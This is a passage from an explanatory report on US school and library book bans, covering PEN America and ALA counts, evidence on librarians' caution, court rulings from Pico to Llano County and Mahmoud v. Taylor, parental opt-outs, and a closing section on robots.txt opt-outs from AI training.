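| Bans recorded | 5,668 | 11,982 |
| Different titles | 4,235 challenged | 7,370 banned |

The American Library Association (ALA) published its figures in *Censorship by the Numbers* (2026), which separately lists another 920 cases in which libraries restricted a book, for example by moving it or requiring a parent's permission. PEN's newest figures appeared in an Associated Press article republished in *PEN America* (Buchanan, 2026). Both organisations campaign against bans, and both miss cases because they depend on news coverage and on people coming forward. Neither figure measures how many books are missing from school libraries today, because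 PEN does not count a book again in later years if it stays off the shelf.

PEN's total is the highest since it began counting in 2021 and 74% above the previous year's. Texas had more than 8,100 of the bans, about two thirds, according to Common Dreams, and Florida had more than 3,200. PEN attributes the rise in Texas to SB 13, but some of it may come from the way PEN counts. Under SB 13, pupils lose access to a book during every challenge, and PEN counts that as a ban, so a Texas book can now enter the total even if the board decides to keep it. The ALA would not count that book.

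Some districts have also begun using AI to decide which books to remove. PEN America reported that one Texas district pulled *To Kill a Mockingbird* and 39 other titles after an AI review. In several cases the AI recommended removing books because other districts had banned them, which is a poor reason, especially if those districts acted on similar advice.

The ALA says pressure groups and officials started 92% of book challenges in 2025, and individual parents less than 3%. These are shares of the titles targeted, so they don't show what share of the complaints came from parents. An administrator who withdraws 500 books from a list counts 500 times as much as a mother who complains about one. The ALA recorded 487 attempts to censor books, and its figures imply about 8,570 challenges to individual titles, or roughly 18 per attempt.

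The 92% also combines different kinds of people. School or library boards and administrators account for 40% of the titles, elected officials and other parts of government for 31%, and pressure groups for 21%. The ALA's view is that the groups swayed the officials. They probably did sway many, but some officials may have agreed with the groups from the start, or thought a state law left them no choice.

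Challenges to library books, displays, events and other services fell from 821 in 2024 to 713 in 2025, according to American Libraries' *ALA Releases State of America's Libraries 2026 Report* (2026). But complaints have become larger. People challenged an average of 273 different titles a year from 2001 to 2020, and 4,235 in 2025. A committee that has to read each book from cover to cover can't get through a list of several hundred.

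In 2023 The Washington Post analysed more than 1,000 complaints about books that school districts had received in the 2021–22 school year, and found that 11 people had filed about 60% of them. The newspaper had asked for records from districts already known for disputes over books, so complaints may be less concentrated elsewhere. Baggett's 100 or so challenges in one county are another example of one person filing many complaints.

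A complaint can be valid even if the person who made it has made 50 others. The Gablers, who were also serial complainers, found hundreds of real errors in Texas history books. But when a few people file most of the complaints, a rise in the total is weak evidence that parents in general have become unhappy with their libraries.

### Do librarians buy less afterwards?

Counts of bans leave out books that librarians decided not to order. To look for these, Kirsten Slungaard Mumma, a professor at Columbia University, checked whether school libraries had acquired 65 books about LGBTQ characters that came out between June and August 2022. Schools in districts where someone had challenged a book in the 2021–22 school year were 55% less likely to have acquired one of the 65, according to Education Week (2023).

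She chose new books that publishers released after most of that school year's challenges, so nobody could have removed them in response to those complaints. Any gap therefore had to come from what libraries bought. The result is consistent with librarians becoming more careful after going through a dispute or watching a colleague go through one.

There are other explanations, though. Schools in poorer areas tended to have fewer library staff and older collections, and a researcher whom Chalkbeat interviewed wondered how much of the gap came from fear and how much from schools choosing maths textbooks over library books. Chalkbeat's *Book challenges may have ‘chilling effects’ on new LGBTQ books* also reported Slungaard Mumma's warning that the study was descriptive. Districts with challenges may already have been buying fewer such books for years. When Education Week published the finding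 in January 2023, the oldest of the 65 books was about seven months old, so some of the missing purchases may only have been late.

One bias could make the measured effect too small. People mostly challenge books that a library owns, so districts with challenges may have started with more LGBTQ books than similar districts without them. The best test would be to follow the same libraries for several years before and after a challenge and compare them with libraries in politically similar districts that had no challenges.

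*Politics and Children's Books* (Slungaard Mumma, 2024) studied 6,631 public school libraries and found that those in conservative areas had fewer books on LGBTQ subjects, race or abortion, although most libraries everywhere had at least some controversial books. Libraries in states that restrict what schools can teach also held fewer such books, even though those laws were about the curriculum. This may be another chilling effect, or voters who wanted the laws may also have elected school boards with similar views.

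Surveys offer more direct evidence of caution. In the late 1950s the sociologist Marjorie Fiske interviewed school and public librarians across California for *Book Selection and Censorship* (1959). Nearly two thirds of those who helped choose books said they had decided against a book because it or its author was controversial, and almost a fifth habitually avoided controversial material. Librarians today may behave differently, and those who do avoid controversial books may not admit it because their profession disapproves.

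The possible penalties have grown since then. Several states have exposed school librarians to criminal charges over books, and *The magic pebble and a lazy bull* (Pappano, 2024) describes librarians as fearful and confused. In January 2024 the advocacy group EveryLibrary was tracking 44 bills of concern in 14 states.

PEN America tried to measure how far caution goes beyond what the law demands. It identified 2,520 bans in 2024–25 in which a state law, or the prospect of one, had played a part. A law required the district to remove the book in only 3% of these cases. PEN attributes the other 97% to fear of breaking the law, including laws that courts had blocked or legislatures had not yet passed. Fear is PEN's interpretation, and some administrators might have used a vague law as an excuse to remove books they already wanted gone. But the figure suggests that the wording of these laws matters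 less than the consequences school officials think they might face.

Two studies differ on whether banning a book makes more people want to read it, as campaigners often say it does. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) compared library loans of prominent banned titles with loans of similar books that had not been banned, and found that loans of the banned titles rose by 12% on average. *Book bans in political context* (Goncalves, Langrock and colleagues, 2024) used sales and online data to follow all the books PEN had recorded as banned in 2021–22, and found that the bans left interest in most of them largely unchanged.

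The results are compatible if publicity helps the few famous titles but not the rest. PEN's list that year had 1,648 different titles, and newspapers wrote about perhaps a few dozen. More loans in other libraries also don't help a child who relies on the school library for books.

### The case for the challengers

People who challenge books have a reasonable complaint about who chooses them. Nobody elects school librarians, who spend public money on books for other people's children. When Escambia's board overruled its committee, voters could hold the three members responsible at the next election, but they have no such power over the librarians who bought *Tango*. The Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank, traces the public dispute over *Gender Queer*, an illustrated memoir with some sexually explicit drawings, to one mother's complaint at a 2021 school board meeting in Fairfax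 County, Virginia. A parent can think such a book unsuitable for a school without wanting to erase gay people from its library.

Librarians also exclude books all the time. They can afford only a small part of what publishers produce, and they regularly discard old or little-used books, which they call weeding. The ALA does not count weeding as a ban when it follows a library's written criteria. That is sensible, but it means that removing the same book can be weeding in one library and censorship in another, depending on the reason.

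Cato's researchers searched school library catalogues for well-known political books and found signs of a liberal tilt. They acknowledged that their list may have missed some conservative books that would have balanced it, and that they looked mainly at non-fiction for older pupils, whereas most disputes are about fiction, often for younger children. They also pointed to Slungaard Mumma's much broader study, which suggests that library collections tend to match the politics of their districts. She found more Christian fiction in conservative areas, and more of the Dr. Seuss books that their publisher discontinued in 2021 over racist imagery. So conservatives in a liberal town, or liberals in a conservative one, may well find that the library has left out books they value.

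These arguments support giving an elected board the final say and making it easy for parents to see what a library holds. They do much less to justify withdrawing a book from everyone before anybody has reviewed it, or letting three districts decide for 41. Parents who believe their library leans to one side could also ask it to buy a book, which takes nothing away from other readers except the money that could have bought a different one. But the ALA's procedure is for challenging books a library already has, and a librarian can usually turn down a suggested purchase without a committee, a written reason or an appeal.

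## What have courts let governments remove, reject or require?

People who lose before a school board or a library can sue. The judge then decides whether officials broke a constitutional limit, usually one in the First Amendment, and not whether the book is any good. What the people suing have to prove depends on which test the judge applies. An email showing that officials disliked a book's ideas can be enough to win under one test but irrelevant under another.

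A federal case starts before a single district judge, who hears the evidence. The loser can appeal to the regional court of appeals, called a circuit, whose rulings bind the district judges in its region. The Fifth Circuit covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and the Eleventh covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The Supreme Court picks which appeals it hears, and *Pico* (1982) is its only ruling on the removal of books from a school library.

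### Proving a bad motive

The Island Trees board described the nine books it removed as anti-American, anti-Christian and "just plain filthy". Steven Pico and the other students said the board removed them because it disliked their ideas. A district judge ruled for the board without a trial, but five of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the ruling came too soon.

Justice Brennan wrote that a board may remove a book because it is pervasively vulgar or unsuitable for teaching, but not if the decisive reason is to keep pupils from ideas the board dislikes. A student who sues under this test has to prove why the board members voted as they did.

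But Brennan's opinion was only a plurality, meaning it had more support than any other on the winning side but less than a majority of the court. Two justices joined all of it and a third, Harry Blackmun, joined most of it. Byron White supplied the fifth vote for a trial but declined to address the First Amendment until the facts were established. When no opinion has a majority, lower courts follow the narrowest ground that the winning justices gave. White's was the narrowest, and it settled no constitutional question. The Fifth, Eighth and Eleventh Circuits have all concluded that *Pico* therefore sets no binding rule on free speech, according to the Eighth Circuit's *Penguin Random House, LLC v. Robbins* (2026).

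Judges still disagree about how to count the votes in *Pico*. Duncan (2025), in *Little v. Llano County*, counted five justices who denied that a government owes anyone access to particular books. Judge Stephen Higginson, dissenting in the same case, counted seven who agreed that officials may not choose library books in a "narrowly partisan or political manner", because three of *Pico*'s four dissenters had conceded the point. Both counts are right, since a library could be free not to stock a given book and still be forbidden to remove one for partisan reasons.

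The Island Trees board put the books back in 1982 rather than defend its motives at trial, so nobody found out whether the students could have proved their case.

*Loewen v. Turnipseed* (1980) shows the kind of evidence such a trial can uncover. James Loewen and Charles Sallis had edited *Mississippi: Conflict and Change*, a ninth-grade history textbook that covered slavery, lynching and the civil rights movement in more detail than its rival. Mississippi appointed seven people to rate the books. The two black raters approved *Conflict and Change*, and the five white raters rejected it. The state could have approved several histories but approved only the rival.

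At the trial, John Turnipseed, one of the white raters, objected to the book's photograph of a lynching. As Loewen later told it, the judge asked whether lynchings had happened in Mississippi, and Turnipseed replied that it was all a long time ago. The judge found that the raters had rejected the book because of how it treated race, without a good educational reason. He also faulted the state for giving the authors no way to contest the rating, and ordered it to put the book on the approved list.

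Most officials are more guarded than Turnipseed, so plaintiffs usually have to rely on indirect evidence of motive. In *Campbell v. St. Tammany Parish School Board* (1995), the Fifth Circuit considered a Louisiana board's removal of *Voodoo & Hoodoo*, a book about African tribal religion that included instructions for spells. Two committees had recommended keeping it for eighth-graders with their parents' permission, but the board ignored them, and many members voted without having read the whole book. The judges found both facts suspicious enough to require a trial.

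Officials can get around a motive test by learning which reasons courts accept. A board that dislikes a novel's politics can usually find a vulgar page to cite instead. The test also makes the same removal lawful in one town and unlawful in the next, depending on what board members wrote in their emails. That may be unavoidable, since removing a book can be routine upkeep of the collection in one place and censorship in another.

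### Showing an educational purpose

Boards can defend their decisions much more easily under the test from *Hazelwood School District v. Kuhlmeier* (1988). A Missouri principal had cut two pages from a newspaper that pupils wrote in a journalism class, because he objected to articles on teenage pregnancy and divorce. The Supreme Court ruled for the school and created a category called school-sponsored speech, which covers activities that people might reasonably think a school has approved, such as a class newspaper or a school play. Schools can edit such speech as long as their actions are "reasonably related to legitimate pedagogical concerns". To win, a challenger has to show that the decision had no sensible connection with teaching.

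*Virgil v. School Board of Columbia County* (1989) applied this to a textbook. A Florida school board had withdrawn the book from an elective humanities course for juniors and seniors after a parent complained about two works in it, Aristophanes' *Lysistrata* and Chaucer's "The Miller's Tale". Neither was required reading. A committee advised keeping the book but not assigning those two works, and the board overruled it.

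The Eleventh Circuit upheld the board under *Hazelwood*, which can protect a board's decision even when judges think it unwise. The judges said they did not endorse this one, and they doubted that masterpieces of Western literature could harm pupils nearly old enough to vote. But they accepted that keeping explicit sexuality and vulgar language away from pupils was a legitimate aim, and the book was still in the school library.

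Courts have decent reasons to defer to schools in this way. Somebody has to decide what a class reads, every choice excludes thousands of other books, and a federal judge has no special skill at teaching literature. But deference also lets a board with a political motive win if it can point to something like swearing.

### Religion

The First Amendment also forbids governments to establish a religion, and courts have used this limit to stop states from banning or requiring material, even when voters clearly supported the ban or requirement.

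Arkansas voters approved a law in 1928 that made it a crime for a public school teacher to use a textbook teaching that humans descended from other animals. In the 1960s Little Rock adopted a biology book with a chapter on evolution. Susan Epperson, who taught there, could not use the book her school had given her without breaking the law. In *Epperson v. Arkansas* (1968) the Supreme Court struck down the law because the state had removed one theory from the curriculum for conflicting with a particular reading of the Bible.

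Instead of banning evolution, Louisiana later required schools that taught it to teach "creation science" as well. The state said it wanted to protect academic freedom, but in *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987) the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that the law's real purpose was religious. Teachers could already present other scientific theories, so the law gave them no new freedom. It also provided for curriculum guides on creation science but not on evolution.

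Plaintiffs in these cases therefore had to prove purpose, much as in *Pico*, but they could do it largely from a law's text and history, without showing what board members were thinking. They could also block a state requirement, which free speech claims seldom do.

It is less clear how strong this protection is now. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022) the Supreme Court said it had abandoned the general test it used in *Edwards* and told judges to look to historical practice, though it did not overrule *Edwards* itself. An older decision, *Abington v. Schempp* (1963), barred devotional Bible reading in public schools but allowed pupils to study the Bible objectively for its literary and historical qualities. Anyone who challenges the Bible passages on the Texas reading list will have to deal with that distinction, and the Texas board has described the list in literary and historical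 terms. (Parents who want only their own child excused bring a different kind of claim, as in *Mozert v. Hawkins County* and *Mahmoud v. Taylor*.)

### When the government is the speaker

When a government expresses its own message, American courts call it government speech and don't apply the free speech clause. The government can favour one viewpoint, so a city that puts up posters against smoking doesn't have to put up others in favour of it. People who disagree can protest and vote, but can't sue to change the message. This is the worst test available for anyone contesting the choice of a book, because even an admission of political motives would not help them.

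The Fifth Circuit applied the government speech doctrine to textbooks in *Chiras v. Miller* (2005). The Texas State Board of Education had rejected Daniel Chiras's high school environmental science textbook after attacks from conservative groups, including the Texas Public Policy Foundation, which later helped develop Bluebonnet. Chiras said the board had discriminated against his views. The court answered that when the board chooses textbooks, "it is the state speaking, and not the textbook author". It also rejected a student's claim that students had a right to the book.

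Chiras and Loewen brought similar complaints against similar state bodies, but Chiras's case never went to trial. Mississippi is in the Fifth Circuit, so Loewen would probably lose a free speech claim there today. He could still argue that the raters had discriminated by race, because the government speech doctrine protects governments only from claims under the free speech clause.

*Chiras* makes some sense for textbooks, since a state that sets a curriculum has a message it wants pupils to learn. A government's message is harder to identify when it stocks a library with books that contradict each other.

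### Seventeen books in Llano County

That was part of the dispute in *Little v. Llano County*. The county, northwest of Austin, Texas, has about 21,000 people and three public library branches. In 2021 residents complained about books they considered pornographic and about "CRT and LGBTQ books" (CRT is critical race theory, an academic approach to racism). The library's director, Amber Milum, removed 17 titles, including *Larry the Farting Leprechaun*, the sex-education book *It's Perfectly Normal*, a history of the Ku Klux Klan and Isabel Wilkerson's *Caste*. The county then replaced its library advisory board with one that included several of the people who had complained.

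Seven library users sued in April 2022. The county's lawyer, Mitchell, wrote in *Brief in Opposition* that Milum discarded nearly 8,000 books in just over a year, using ordinary criteria such as damage and lack of demand. He argued that she could hardly have removed the 17 books for their opinions, because she had not read any of them. Higginson thought that her not having read them suggested the opposite, since she had pulled several within a week of getting a list from one of the objectors. The head librarian at one branch testified that 11 of the 17 removals broke the library's own guidelines, and the county's lawyers did not cross-examine her.

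The district judge found that the county had probably acted to suppress ideas and ordered it to put the books back. On appeal, one judge would have returned all 17 books, another eight, and the third, Duncan, none. Seventeen Fifth Circuit judges then reheard the case and, in May 2025, dismissed the free speech claims by 10 votes to 7, without a trial.

The library users had relied on a right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has recognised in several cases. Writing for the ten judges in the majority, Duncan pointed out that officials in those cases had interfered with private speech to willing listeners, for example by banning door-to-door leaflets or holding up political mail. The Llano users wanted the government itself to supply them with books. If the county stopped lending a book, people could still buy it or borrow a friend's copy.

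He also saw no logical way to limit such lawsuits to removals. A library keeps a book from readers whether it discards the book or never buys it. If readers could sue over a discarded book, they could also sue over one the library never bought, and judges would end up supervising every library's purchases. Judge James Ho added a comparison with employment law, where no court would let an agency refuse to hire people because of their race, even if it never fired anyone for that reason.

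The majority's most effective argument was about librarians' ordinary work. The Texas state library's manual tells them to discard books with racial or gender bias, or with outdated ideas about politics and family life. Duncan called this viewpoint discrimination but thought it sensible. At the hearing, he asked the library users' lawyer whether a library could remove a racist book by a former Klansman because it disliked the book's views. The lawyer said no, which Duncan thought absurd. He concluded that judges could not reliably tell an "unsuitable" book from one whose ideas someone dislikes, and the court overruled *Campbell*.

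Seven of the ten judges went further and held that a library's choices are government speech. They didn't claim that the county speaks through the books, so a library with a copy of *Mein Kampf* is not praising Hitler. Its message lies in the selection: "These books are worth reading." They relied on a 2009 case in which the Supreme Court had let a Utah city choose which donated monuments to display in a park. They also went through three factors that the Supreme Court uses to identify government speech:

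- *History.* Early public libraries chose books to improve their readers. Novels made up only 2% of one New Hampshire town's collection in the 1830s, because many educators thought them harmful.
- *Public perception.* Someone annoyed to find no Stephen King on the shelves would complain to the library board, not to Stephen King.
- *Control.* Librarians and the officials above them decide what goes on the shelves.

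Neither the seven dissenters nor the other three judges in the majority joined the government speech reasoning. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, explained that this reasoning therefore isn't binding, even in the Fifth Circuit. The court's ruling against a right to receive information is binding there.

### The dissent's reply

Higginson said the majority had answered a claim the users had not made. They wanted protection from officials who remove books to suppress ideas, not a right to any particular book. In their words, the rule they wanted "regulates the way in which books are removed, not which books a library shelves". Under that rule, the county could still have discarded the history of the Klan if it was falling apart or out of date.

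He gave practical reasons for distinguishing between removing a book and not buying it. A library can have many reasons not to buy a book, starting with money. It has few good reasons to throw out a book it already judged worth buying if the book is sound and accurate, readers borrow it, and there is room on the shelf. He quoted Justice David Souter, who wrote in 2003 that "we can smell a rat" when a library removes such a book.

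The Fifth Circuit had followed *Campbell* for thirty years with very little litigation, which suggests that judges could apply such a rule, despite the claim that they couldn't. Courts also decide what people's motives were in many other kinds of case. The dissenters in *Pico*, on whom the majority relied, had excused school boards partly because pupils could still find the books in a public library, but the Llano case was about the public library itself. Higginson added that many people can't afford to buy every book they want to read.

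When asked at the hearing whether a public library could remove every book about hunting, the county's lawyer said he thought free speech law would allow it, but he hoped politics would prevent it. Higginson replied that the First Amendment exists to protect people who lose politically. He also noted that no court had ever ruled that removing a public library's books counts as government speech, and that the Supreme Court has warned against extending the government speech doctrine to cover censorship.

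Neither side has a fully satisfactory rule. The majority would let officials remove all of one party's books from a library. Higginson would forbid them to remove books they find "inappropriate, offensive, or otherwise undesirable", which seems to protect the Klansman's book, though he never said whether it would. Blackmun's narrower rule in *Pico* would bar officials from removing books out of partisan or political disapproval of their ideas. That deals with the hunting books and leaves librarians more room for ordinary judgement, but it would still produce hard cases, since plenty of people regard racism as a political matter.

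The argument over removing books versus not buying them also matters for training data. A filter rejects a web page before it joins a corpus, so nearly every exclusion looks like a decision not to buy. Even if private developers had to obey the First Amendment, Higginson's rule would apply to few of their choices.

The users asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that it would "immunize flagrant viewpoint discrimination". Mitchell conceded that the justices would have to settle the question eventually, but advised them to wait for appeals in three other circuits. The justices refused the case in December 2025. Their refusal does not mean that they agreed with the Fifth Circuit, and judges outside that circuit remain free to disagree with it.

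### Where the cases stood in December 2026

| Dispute | Who won the latest ruling | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Llano County's 17 books | The county | Supreme Court refused review, December 2025 |
| Iowa's ban on school library books that describe sex acts | The state | Sent back to the district court, April 2026 |
| Florida's HB 1069 | Publishers and authors | State's appeal argued, April 2026 |
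| *And Tango Makes Three* in Escambia County | The school board | Authors' appeal before the Eleventh Circuit |
| Other removed books in Escambia County | The challengers | Board members must testify, October 2026 |
| Books and lessons in US military schools | The students | Court order extended, November 2026 |

Iowa's law bars school libraries from holding any book that describes a sex act, and HB 1069 has a similar rule for books that someone challenges. Both rules apply regardless of a book's merits. Courts reached opposite results on the two laws because they used different tests.

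In the Middle District of Florida's *Penguin Random House LLC v. Gibson* (2025), the judge measured the law against the standard for material that is obscene for minors, which considers a work's value as a whole. Jensen (2025), in *The Blueprint of Censorship In 2026 Is Florida, Right Now*, a newsletter opposed to book bans, reported that none of the books named in the case met that standard. A state that has to weigh a serious novel as a whole can hardly justify removing it for one scene. According to Jensen, Florida's appeal relies heavily on the Llano decision, and 21 other states have backed the appeal.

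An Iowa judge had also used the obscenity standard, among others, and blocked the law. In April 2026 the Eighth Circuit said that was a mistake. It treated a school library as part of the curriculum, because staff run it and its purpose is to add to pupils' knowledge, and therefore applied *Hazelwood*. The court found that keeping descriptions of sex out of schools easily counts as a legitimate educational concern. It considered whether the law could stand as a whole because the plaintiffs had dropped their narrower request to block it only as it applied to them.

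This decision may matter more for schools than Llano does. If the library is part of the curriculum, Brennan's distinction between required reading and library books no longer applies, and a state can prohibit a class of books by giving one plausible educational reason.

In 2024 the same court had doubted that the public would see a school library's choices as government speech, since a government that spoke through all those books would be "babbling prodigiously and incoherently". Duncan thought this confused the books with the act of choosing them. The 2026 judges repeated the doubt but did not need to resolve it, because the state won under *Hazelwood*. The disagreement between the two circuits has therefore made no practical difference to Iowa pupils so far.

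The two Florida rulings, one against HB 1069 and one for the Escambia board over *Tango*, came within seven weeks of each other. Neither binds other judges, and both went to the Eleventh Circuit on appeal. Law360's *11th Circ. Urged To Undo School's Ban On Penguins Book* reported that by late September 2026 *Tango*'s authors were arguing there that the district judge had invented a new exception allowing governments to regulate private speech.

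### Making officials explain themselves

Lawsuits are a good way to get answers from reluctant people. A witness under oath has to give reasons, whereas the Texas textbook board can overrule its reviewers without recording one. Much of what is known about Llano County comes from emails and testimony in the case, including that the new library advisory board stopped taking public comments and then closed its meetings.

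PEN America, along with authors, parents and a publisher, sued over a number of the Escambia school district's book removals. Soule (2026) reported in *The Escambia school board deposed students* that the board's side questioned the student plaintiffs under oath, including a seven-year-old who wanted to read a picture book. But when the plaintiffs wanted to question board members, the members claimed legislative privilege, which protects lawmakers from having to testify about their lawmaking.

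On 19 October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit ruled against the board members. Judge Brasher (2026), in *PEN American Center, Inc. v. Escambia County School District*, wrote that members act as administrators, not legislators, when they decide whether a particular book breaks an existing policy. Escambia's procedure supported this, because it describes the board as hearing an "appeal" and requires it to state its reasons for removing a book. A written procedure can make officials answerable in court even if they ignored it at the time.

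Law360's *Florida Board Must Testify In Book Ban Suit, 11th Circ. Says* explained that the panel was split and that the privilege still covers a board's adoption of a general policy. This could encourage boards to remove books by general rule instead of one at a time. In June 2025 Escambia's board had told its superintendent to remove every pornographic or age-inappropriate book on a state list "without further review". An order like that removes more books with less thought than a vote on *Tango*, but members might find it easier to claim the privilege for it.

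### Delay, and the limits of a court order

Courts take years to resolve these disputes. The Island Trees students sued in 1977, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1982, long after Pico had left school. Loewen and Sallis waited more than five years for a ruling after their book was rejected. The Llano case lasted more than three and a half years before the Supreme Court declined to hear it, and no court ever held a trial on why the 17 books were removed.

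A judge can shorten the wait with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case goes on. The students who sued over books and lessons removed from military schools won one in October 2025, but it covered only the schools they attended at the time, and military families move often. Law360's *DOD Book Ban Injunction Will Follow Transferring Students* reported that in early November 2026 the judge extended the order to follow each of those students to any school the Defense Department runs. The extension doesn't help classmates who didn't sue and who move to another military school.

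Courts can also narrow or end temporary orders. They narrowed the Llano order in 2024 and ended it in 2025, so a librarian following the case would have learned little about which books were safe to keep.

Even a plaintiff who wins gets a limited remedy. Judges can strike down a ban or a requirement, or order a board to put a book back, but they can't make the board choose well. When the judge in *Loewen* put *Mississippi: Conflict and Change* on the approved list, each school district in the state could still order the other book. Judges also have no budget or staff to read the alternatives, and they see only the books somebody has sued over, so they don't review passages that a cautious publisher quietly left out.

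## Can objectors be excused without changing the text for everyone?

A parent who objects to a schoolbook can ask for an opt-out instead of the book's removal. The class still reads the book while the parent's child does something else, and nobody has to decide whether the book is any good. Schools have often refused to allow this, even though it seems like an easy solution for people who will never agree about books. Parents lost the first of the two best-known lawsuits over such refusals and won the second, which was decided 38 years later.

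### A reading series in Tennessee

In 1983 the schools of Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a Holt, Rinehart and Winston reading series for grades 1 to 8. Vicki Frost, a born-again Christian, found a story about telepathy in her daughter's sixth-grade book. She then spent more than 200 hours on the series and sorted her objections into 17 categories, including evolution, magic and pacifism.

A middle school agreed to let pupils whose parents objected leave the room during reading lessons and work from an older textbook in the library or an office. That November the county board voted unanimously to end all such arrangements, and schools suspended several children who still refused to read the books. Seven families sued. Most of their children moved to religious schools, homeschooling or schools in another county, but one went back because his family could not afford anything else.

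The trial judge ordered the schools to excuse the children from reading lessons and let them learn reading at home. The appeals court reversed that order in *Mozert v. Hawkins City Board of Education*. Chief Judge Lively (1987) reasoned that the schools had exposed the children to ideas without making them affirm a belief or do anything their religion forbade. A pupil who had to comment on a story could give the Biblical view of it. Parents who wanted to avoid the ideas altogether could use a church school or teach at home. Education Week reported that the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the families' appeal.

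A school can easily excuse a child from one story, but the case also showed that when a parent objects to a theme running through eight years of schooling, there is no particular lesson for the child to leave. Frost said her main objection was to the series as a whole. She could accept an occasional mention of role reversal or one-world government, but not the steady repetition. In grades 1 to 4, teachers used the readers throughout the day alongside other subjects, and the schools deliberately brought ideas from the readers into other courses.

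### Storybooks in Maryland

In the 2022–23 school year, Montgomery County, Maryland, added five storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its elementary English lessons. At first the schools told parents when a class would use the books and excused children whose parents asked. Within a year the board ended both practices, saying it could not handle the growing number of requests without serious disruption. Parents of several faiths sued and won 6 to 3 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Mahmoud et al. v. Taylor et al* (2025).

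Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion took its test from a 1972 case about Amish families who wanted to end their children's schooling after eighth grade. A school burdens parents' religious freedom if it requires their children to take part in teaching that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs the parents want to pass on, or that substantially interferes with a child's religious development. Judges must consider the family's beliefs, the child's age, and whether the school presents the material neutrally or presses children to conform. If they find a burden, the school must excuse the child unless its refusal is narrowly tailored to an interest of the highest order.

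Alito thought the storybooks plainly failed. In one, a whole kingdom cheers the wedding of a prince and a knight, and he doubted a five-year-old would notice that popular approval doesn't make something right. The board had also suggested that teachers call it "hurtful" if a child said that someone born a girl can't be a boy. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed out that the child in the board's example begins with "That's weird", which a teacher might reasonably discourage. The board could hardly call opt-outs unworkable when it already allowed them for its unit on sexuality, as Maryland law required.

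Alito rejected the two ideas behind *Mozert*. He held that calling a lesson mere "exposure" does not settle whether it burdens religion, and that parents' freedom to leave the public schools does not answer their objection. Many private elementary schools in the county cost $10,000 or more a year, home teaching takes up a parent's working hours, and these families already paid taxes for the public schools. The Hawkins County families would have a better case today, but they might still lose, because some of their children were older and the appeals court had found no evidence that teachers pushed any belief.

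The justices ordered the county to tell the parents before using any of the five books, or a similar one, and to excuse their children. They gave the parents no say over what other children read. According to Lapis (2026), a commentary on education law, the right belongs to parents, not necessarily to students. A student may therefore not be able to use it to skip an assigned work such as *Hamlet*.

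### Have schools dropped the books?

Sotomayor predicted that opt-outs would change the text for everyone. The country has more than 370 religious groups, and a school that must warn parents has to guess what each group might object to. It then has to write alternative assignments and exams and find someone to supervise the excused children. Few districts could afford this work or a lawsuit. She expected some to "strip their curricula of content that risks generating religious objections", starting with books about gay and transgender people and perhaps moving on to evolution or the history of vaccines.

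So far the burden looks small in the county where the case began. *The Banner*, a Maryland news outlet, obtained the opt-out forms for the first four months of the new system and found that 56 families had asked to have children excused, in a district with more than 156,000 pupils. Most had children in elementary school, and most objected to gay and transgender characters or to themes of diversity. But the requests also covered Anne Frank's stories, a picture book about a girl's hijab and, in the case of a family of Jehovah's Witnesses, the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*. One parent of a high school student wanted a different book about institutional racism, with less violence and swearing.

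These figures are hard to reconcile with the board's earlier complaint of unsustainable numbers of absent children, or with the hundreds of parents who had pleaded for opt-outs. Some families may not know what will be taught. The county now gives parents a short overview of each grading period, which the parents' lawyer, Eric Baxter, considers not detailed enough. Teachers may also have quietly stopped using the books, which would leave parents with less to object to. *The Banner*'s count of forms can't rule that out.

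Other districts may focus more on the cost. Under a 2026 settlement, Montgomery County must pay the families $1.5 million plus their legal fees, The Banner reported, and a court will keep supervising the district, according to K-12 Dive. A principal elsewhere might well decide not to use a picture book to avoid the same risk.

No one has yet shown that many schools have removed books because of opt-outs. The California School Boards Association's *Report finds that support for opt-outs waivers when people consider the consequences* quotes researchers who thought districts might remove such books altogether, but that too was a prediction. A teacher survey described in Newsday found that 56% had chosen to limit political or social topics in class, up 13 points since the spring, but it did not link the rise to opt-outs. *Mahmoud* applies nationwide, so if it were a major cause of removals, recorded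 bans should be less concentrated in Texas and Florida. But these counts would miss a teacher who picks a different story.

A Massachusetts case suggests that schools may find it harder to give parents notice than to excuse their children. After the father of a kindergartener in Lexington made a broad opt-out request, a judge ordered the school to give him copies of all planned materials showing gay or transgender characters or advocacy, so that he could say which ones he was challenging. The ACLU of Massachusetts, which supports inclusive lessons, stresses that this temporary order covers only one parent, and it reads *Mahmoud* as not requiring schools to notify every family in advance.

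Parents like opt-outs in principle. Silver, Polikoff and Saavedra (2025) report that surveys consistently find majority support for them, but that this support drops sharply among voters of all political leanings once they hear about the burdens and lost learning. In a school, those burdens are at least limited, because the book is a separate object and the child can go to another room.

### Authors can keep their text out

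In AI, "opt-out" usually refers to authors and publishers asking developers not to train on their work. A site owner can post a file called robots.txt that names crawlers and lists the pages each should avoid. For example, a newspaper can refuse OpenAI's training crawler while admitting Google's search crawler. The convention dates from the 1990s, when people mainly worried about crawlers overloading their servers.

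A site's robots.txt file lists crawlers by name rather than by purpose, so the owner has to keep up with every new one. Refusing Common Crawl's crawler also shuts out academics who use its copies for other research. Newer signals let a site permit search but refuse training. The network company Cloudflare introduced one in 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, began work on a common vocabulary for such signals that year.

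European law gives these refusals some force. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis, unless the owner has reserved that right, normally in machine-readable form if the work is online. Research institutions may copy for scientific purposes even if the owner has reserved the right. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting reservations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a 2025 code of practice that commits them to follow robots.txt, but Meta refused to sign. Elsewhere compliance is largely voluntary, and robots.txt can't block a crawler that ignores it.

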